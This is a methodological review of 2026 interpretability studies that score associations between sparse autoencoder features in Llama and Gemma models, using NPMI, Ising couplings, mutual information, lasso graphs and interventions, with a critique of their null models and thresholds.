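Bhalla and colleagues' comparison seems to be the only one from 2026 that tests several association scores on the same language-model features against groups fixed in advance. They took the three features most involved in representing each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. A good score should separate the 9 pairs of features that share a concept from the 27 pairs that don't.

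The best measures were the Ising couplings and the share of one feature's firings on which the other is also active. Pearson correlation and the cosine similarity of directions failed. The paper places pointwise mutual information in neither group.

Nine features can be divided into three groups of three in 280 ways, so a score that recovers the right division probably did not do so by luck. The simple share is zero for features that never fire together, so it could succeed only if features for the same concept fired together at least sometimes. The test therefore did not show how the scores handle complete mutual exclusion, one of the main reasons for using an Ising model.

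Bhalla and colleagues also built an artificial benchmark with a known answer. They placed 48 curved shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in a space of 128 dimensions, mixed a few of them at a time, and trained autoencoders with 512 features on the mixtures. The Ising couplings grouped the features largely by the shape they represented. Computing the other four scores on this benchmark would give a much larger comparison than the nine features do.

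On the full Llama dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

An Ising model accounts for unequal firing rates and for indirect links through other features in the model. It cannot, in general, separate features that jointly represent one concept from features whose concepts merely occur together in text, although Bhalla and colleagues hope that it does. If texts often pair two concepts directly, the coupling between their features will be positive, just as it is for two features that jointly represent temperature.

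### Planted associations in text

Planting texts in realistic data provides a known answer. Jiang and colleagues added 10 texts written by a language model to 990 from the Pile. Some of the added texts were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained the rules of baseball in slang, and some argued for conservative economics in an academic tone. They ran all the texts through Llama 3.3 70B, used a dictionary of 65,536 features for its layer 50, and counted how often features fired in the same document.

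A search for pairs of features with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels recovered the planted associations. Requiring dissimilar labels excludes obvious links such as "dog" and "pet". A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found the planted associations only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the texts.

A second test used 10,000 texts, of which between 0.1% and 1% were planted. The share of relevant pairs among the search results rose with the percentage planted. The language model was given the same corpus in ten batches of 1,000. When 1% of the texts were planted, it detected the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one. At 0.2%, it detected only one of the four planted associations, in a single batch. The comparison somewhat favours the feature search, which pooled evidence from all 10,000 texts.

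The planted links suited NPMI because they joined concepts that are both fairly rare in the Pile. Suppose one feature fires only on the 10 planted texts, and the other fires on those 10 and some of the remaining 990. NPMI then exceeds 0.6 only if the second feature fires on at most 6.3% of all texts. If the second feature were an academic tone present in 10% of texts, NPMI would be 0.5, even though every planted text had that tone. In the larger test, Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 with 50 planted texts among 10,000, so the second feature could fire on no more than 144 texts. The search can therefore find a planted association only if the dictionary has a sufficiently narrow feature for each of the two concepts.

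NPMI also needs a minimum count. If 5,000 unrelated features each fired in just one of 1,000 texts, about 12,500 pairs would share their only text by chance, and each pair would score the maximum of 1.

#### Why they chose NPMI

The appendix compares NPMI with a measure that Jiang and colleagues call conditional occurrence, the larger of $P(i\mid j)$ and $P(j\mid i)$. This equals the overlap coefficient, because the larger share always has the rarer feature in its denominator. They consider it easier to interpret than NPMI and better at capturing one-directional links, such as most comments about one group being offensive, but note that it does not control for how common each feature is.

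They computed conditional occurrence and NPMI for a million random pairs of features in 5,000 texts from the Pile. They chose NPMI because many more pairs scored high on conditional occurrence, which made it harder to set a useful threshold. This practical reason doesn't show that NPMI makes fewer errors. A feature that is active in most documents has a high overlap with nearly every rarer one, so unequal firing rates would produce this excess of high conditional occurrence scores.

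In one of their examples, a language model judged that 90% of internet comments with profanity also expressed strong disapproval or contempt, while only 8% of the disapproving comments contained profanity. Conditional occurrence is 0.90, but NPMI is only 0.41. A threshold of 0.6 on NPMI would discard this link, even though an analyst who wanted to know what profanity signals would want it.

The appendix also describes a filter for feature pairs that shared documents only because they fired on the same or neighbouring tokens. This often happened because both features tracked the same concept under different labels. Jiang and colleagues removed these pairs as trivial, but an analyst searching for near-duplicates would keep them.

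#### Checking links with a language-model judge

For real data, Jiang and colleagues took 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 texts from the Pile and collected pairs of features with an NPMI above 0.6 and dissimilar labels. They wrote new labels for the features, had a language model judge which texts contained each concept, and recomputed NPMI from these judgements. The recomputed scores were generally higher than those for pairs proposed by a language model, pairs from a topic model based on word counts, and 100 random pairs of features.

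The check guards against misleading labels, because a link fails if the texts do not contain the concepts that the labels name. It is weaker against chance, because the judge read texts from the collection in which the search found the pair, and a coincidence in those texts would pass. The random pairs are not a full null model either. The labelled features form about 1.9 billion pairs, and the highest scores among so many would exceed those of 100 random pairs even if every feature were independent. Searching half of the texts and giving the judge the other half would fix this.

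The judge also cannot detect a shared cause. It can confirm that question-and-answer text and software occur together in the Pile, but it cannot detect that this happens because StackExchange supplies both. Differences in document length are another possible cause.

### Groups built from mutual information

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used associations between features to predict what a model would learn from a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with about 65,000 features on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and recorded whether each feature fired in each text sample. (The autoencoder is at layer 24 according to the main text, but layer 20 according to the appendix.) They then computed the mutual information of each pair of features, divided it by the geometric mean of the two features' entropies, and kept the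 top 1% of pairs as links. A community detection algorithm sorted the features into groups, 814 of which had at least four members.

Keeping a fixed percentage of pairs does not test for chance associations, because it would produce the same number of links even if all the features were independent. If all 65,536 features took part, the top 1% would be about 21 million links, or 655 per feature. The paper describes no null model for these links, so the cutoff cannot show how many are real.

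Mutual information also has no sign, which matters more for whole samples than for tokens. Suppose a corpus is half English and half another language, and each language has a feature that is active in all of its samples and no others. The two features never share a sample, but their normalized mutual information is 1, so they could end up in the same group as features that do occur together.

The evidence for the groups is indirect. Dolci, a public dataset, contains about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For each group, Bhalla and colleagues measured how much more often its features fired in the preferred answers. They then trained the model on these preferences and compared its answers before and after. The changes predicted from the firing differences accounted for 90% of the variance in the observed changes ($R^2=0.9$).

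This is strong evidence that the features predict what the model learns, but not that the links between them are right. A feature that is more common in preferred answers may become more common after training regardless of its group. Suppose each feature's observed change equals its predicted change plus independent noise, and the prediction explains half of the variance for single features. For random groups of ten, averaging reduces signal and noise equally, so $R^2$ stays at 0.5. If all ten features in each group had the same predicted change, averaging would reduce only the noise, and $R^2$ would rise to 0.91. Repeating the analysis with random groups of the same sizes would show how much the grouping contributes.

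The paper's second method groups features by how their standardized activations vary across examples, which makes it close to Pearson correlation. It reached an $R^2$ of only 0.58, but it had a harder task, predicting how answers change for particular kinds of prompts, many of which make up about 0.1% of the data. The lower score therefore doesn't show that mutual information is the better measure.

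Bhalla and colleagues checked their conclusions about the preference data by splitting the data in half and keeping only effects with the same sign in both halves. This removes many unstable effects, although an effect due only to noise would still pass half the time. The check applies to how groups of features relate to groups of examples, so it doesn't test which features belong together.

### Feature graphs

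Graphs based on conditional dependence are meant to exclude indirect links. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds them with the nodewise lasso for Gemma Scope autoencoders. It uses text from FineWeb, a large sample of web pages, and WMDP-bio, the biology part of a benchmark on hazardous knowledge. The graphs are sparse, stable under resampling and contain many small neighbourhoods of features with related meanings. Their structure is partly shared between the two collections of text and partly specific to one.

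A pilot of the same kind of method measured how many links remain at each level of strictness. It used a dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B and random text from FineWeb. It screened pairs by correlation with a limit on the false discovery rate, kept the strongest candidates for each feature, ran the lasso on them, and accepted a link only if the lasso selected each feature as a predictor of the other. The pilot repeated this on 30 random samples and paired each with a null run that shuffled every feature's activations separately.

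| Samples in which a link appears | Links observed | Links expected by chance | Estimated false share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

A single run is nearly useless for deciding which links are real, but requiring links to appear at least twice removes almost all those produced by the null runs. The first row overstates the problem, though, because it includes about 55,000 links from the second row that exceed what chance explains. At most 73% of the links in the first row can therefore be false. The shuffled data produced more one-off links than the real data, probably because real neighbours displace chance ones in the regressions.

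The null runs also show that the method favours certain pairs even when no association exists. Each run produced about 6,600 links. If these had fallen at random among the 8.6 billion pairs, only about two would have appeared in more than one run, but 1,981 did. Shuffling preserves firing rates, so the likely reason is that features with certain rates are more easily linked by chance.

Requiring a link to appear in all 30 samples excludes too many real links. A real link that the method detects 80% of the time has a 0.1% chance of appearing in every sample, and even one that it detects 99% of the time has only a 74% chance. If two samples are enough, a link that the method detects only 10% of the time has an 82% chance of inclusion. The 302 links found in all 30 samples connect 227 features, or about 0.2% of the dictionary. Many are near-duplicates, and the clearest groups are grammatical,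 such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", "has been", and words such as "which" and "who" followed by verbs. These are common in any English text, so their features fire often enough for the links to appear in every sample.

#### What screening leaves out

The pilot's main caveat is that the lasso is applied only to pairs that passed the correlation screen. The resulting network is a thinned-out correlation network, so it cannot contain a link that correlation misses. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.5 with a third, one positive and one negative, and a correlation of zero with each other. Their partial correlation is 0.33, but the screen discards the pair before the lasso is applied. The screen also discards pairs of mutually exclusive rare features, because their correlation is always close to zero.

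Screening can also leave in indirect links, though this is unlikely with a single common cause. If a code feature fully explains the correlation between brackets and semicolons, that correlation is the product of their correlations with code, so code ranks at least as high as semicolons on the bracket feature's list of candidates. The risk is greater with several weak causes. If two features each have a correlation of 0.2 with the same ten independent causes, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is 0.4. A short list of candidates for either feature would include the other feature and omit most of the causes, so the lasso would report a direct link between the two.

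The ICML paper screens by support instead of correlation. If support means how often two features fire together, this avoids the first problem for pairs that co-fire but still loses pairs that never do. The paper reports that neither raw correlations nor the similarity of directions explains its graphs well, and link strength in the pilot was also only weakly related to the similarity of directions. Random links would be explained just as poorly, so this does not show that the links are correct. Evidence for that has to come from the stability results and the null runs.

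The pilot's method, autoencoders and web text closely match the paper's, so the two are better treated as one line of evidence than as independent confirmations. Both make chance an unlikely explanation for the stable links. But the null runs shuffle each feature separately, which also destroys bursts and shared topics, so they cannot rule out either as the source of the links. Links that appear in both web pages and biology texts are less likely to come from the make-up of one corpus. The lasso's adjustment for other features is also only approximate, because Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume Gaussian variables and activations are not Gaussian.

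### Testing groups by intervention

Switching features off or amplifying them tests their effect on the model's output, which counting co-firings cannot do. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped features that fired together on a handful of prompts. They formed groups for concepts, such as particular countries, and for relations, such as "capital city of". Switching a group off changed the model's answers predictably. Amplifying a group produced answers that would be right for a different question, and combining a concept group with a relation group changed both parts of the answer together.

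Most of the concept groups appeared from the first layer, while the more abstract relation groups were mostly in later layers. The groups captured concepts and relations more completely than single features did, without losing specificity.

Five prompts would be very weak evidence on their own. They allow only 32 patterns of presence and absence, so in a dictionary of thousands of features, a great many must share a pattern by chance. The interventions make up for this, because amplifying a group of features that had merely coincided on those prompts would be unlikely to change the answer from one country to another. Balcells and colleagues instead used correlations, which take less compute, to map links across all text rather than causal relations on particular prompts.

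Deng and colleagues show that the groups have a joint effect, which does not require their members to depend on one another. One feature might do most of the work, or each might contribute separately. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could switch off two features separately and then together. If $E_A$, $E_B$ and $E_{AB}$ are the resulting changes in the score of the original answer, the interaction is

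$$I=E_{AB}-E_A-E_B.$$

If two features each contribute half of an effect of size 1, $I=0$. If they are near-copies that can replace each other, switching off either one changes nothing and switching off both removes the effect, so $I=1$. If the effect requires both features, switching off either one removes all of it, so $I=-1$. Two features can have a high co-firing score in any of these cases.

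Interventions on the text can also test whether a model has learned an association from its training data. After finding the link between mathematical prompts and "hope" in 10,000 examples of Tulu-3's training data, Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts that varied five properties, including whether the problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. Tulu-3 added "I hope it is correct" mainly when a problem had both, and sometimes even when it was a coding problem. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned from the same base model, never added the phrase. The phrase had entered the data through a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data.

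The new prompts separated properties that had occurred together in the training data, which a larger sample of the same data could not have done. They also showed that the original link was too broad, since mathematics alone did not trigger the phrase.
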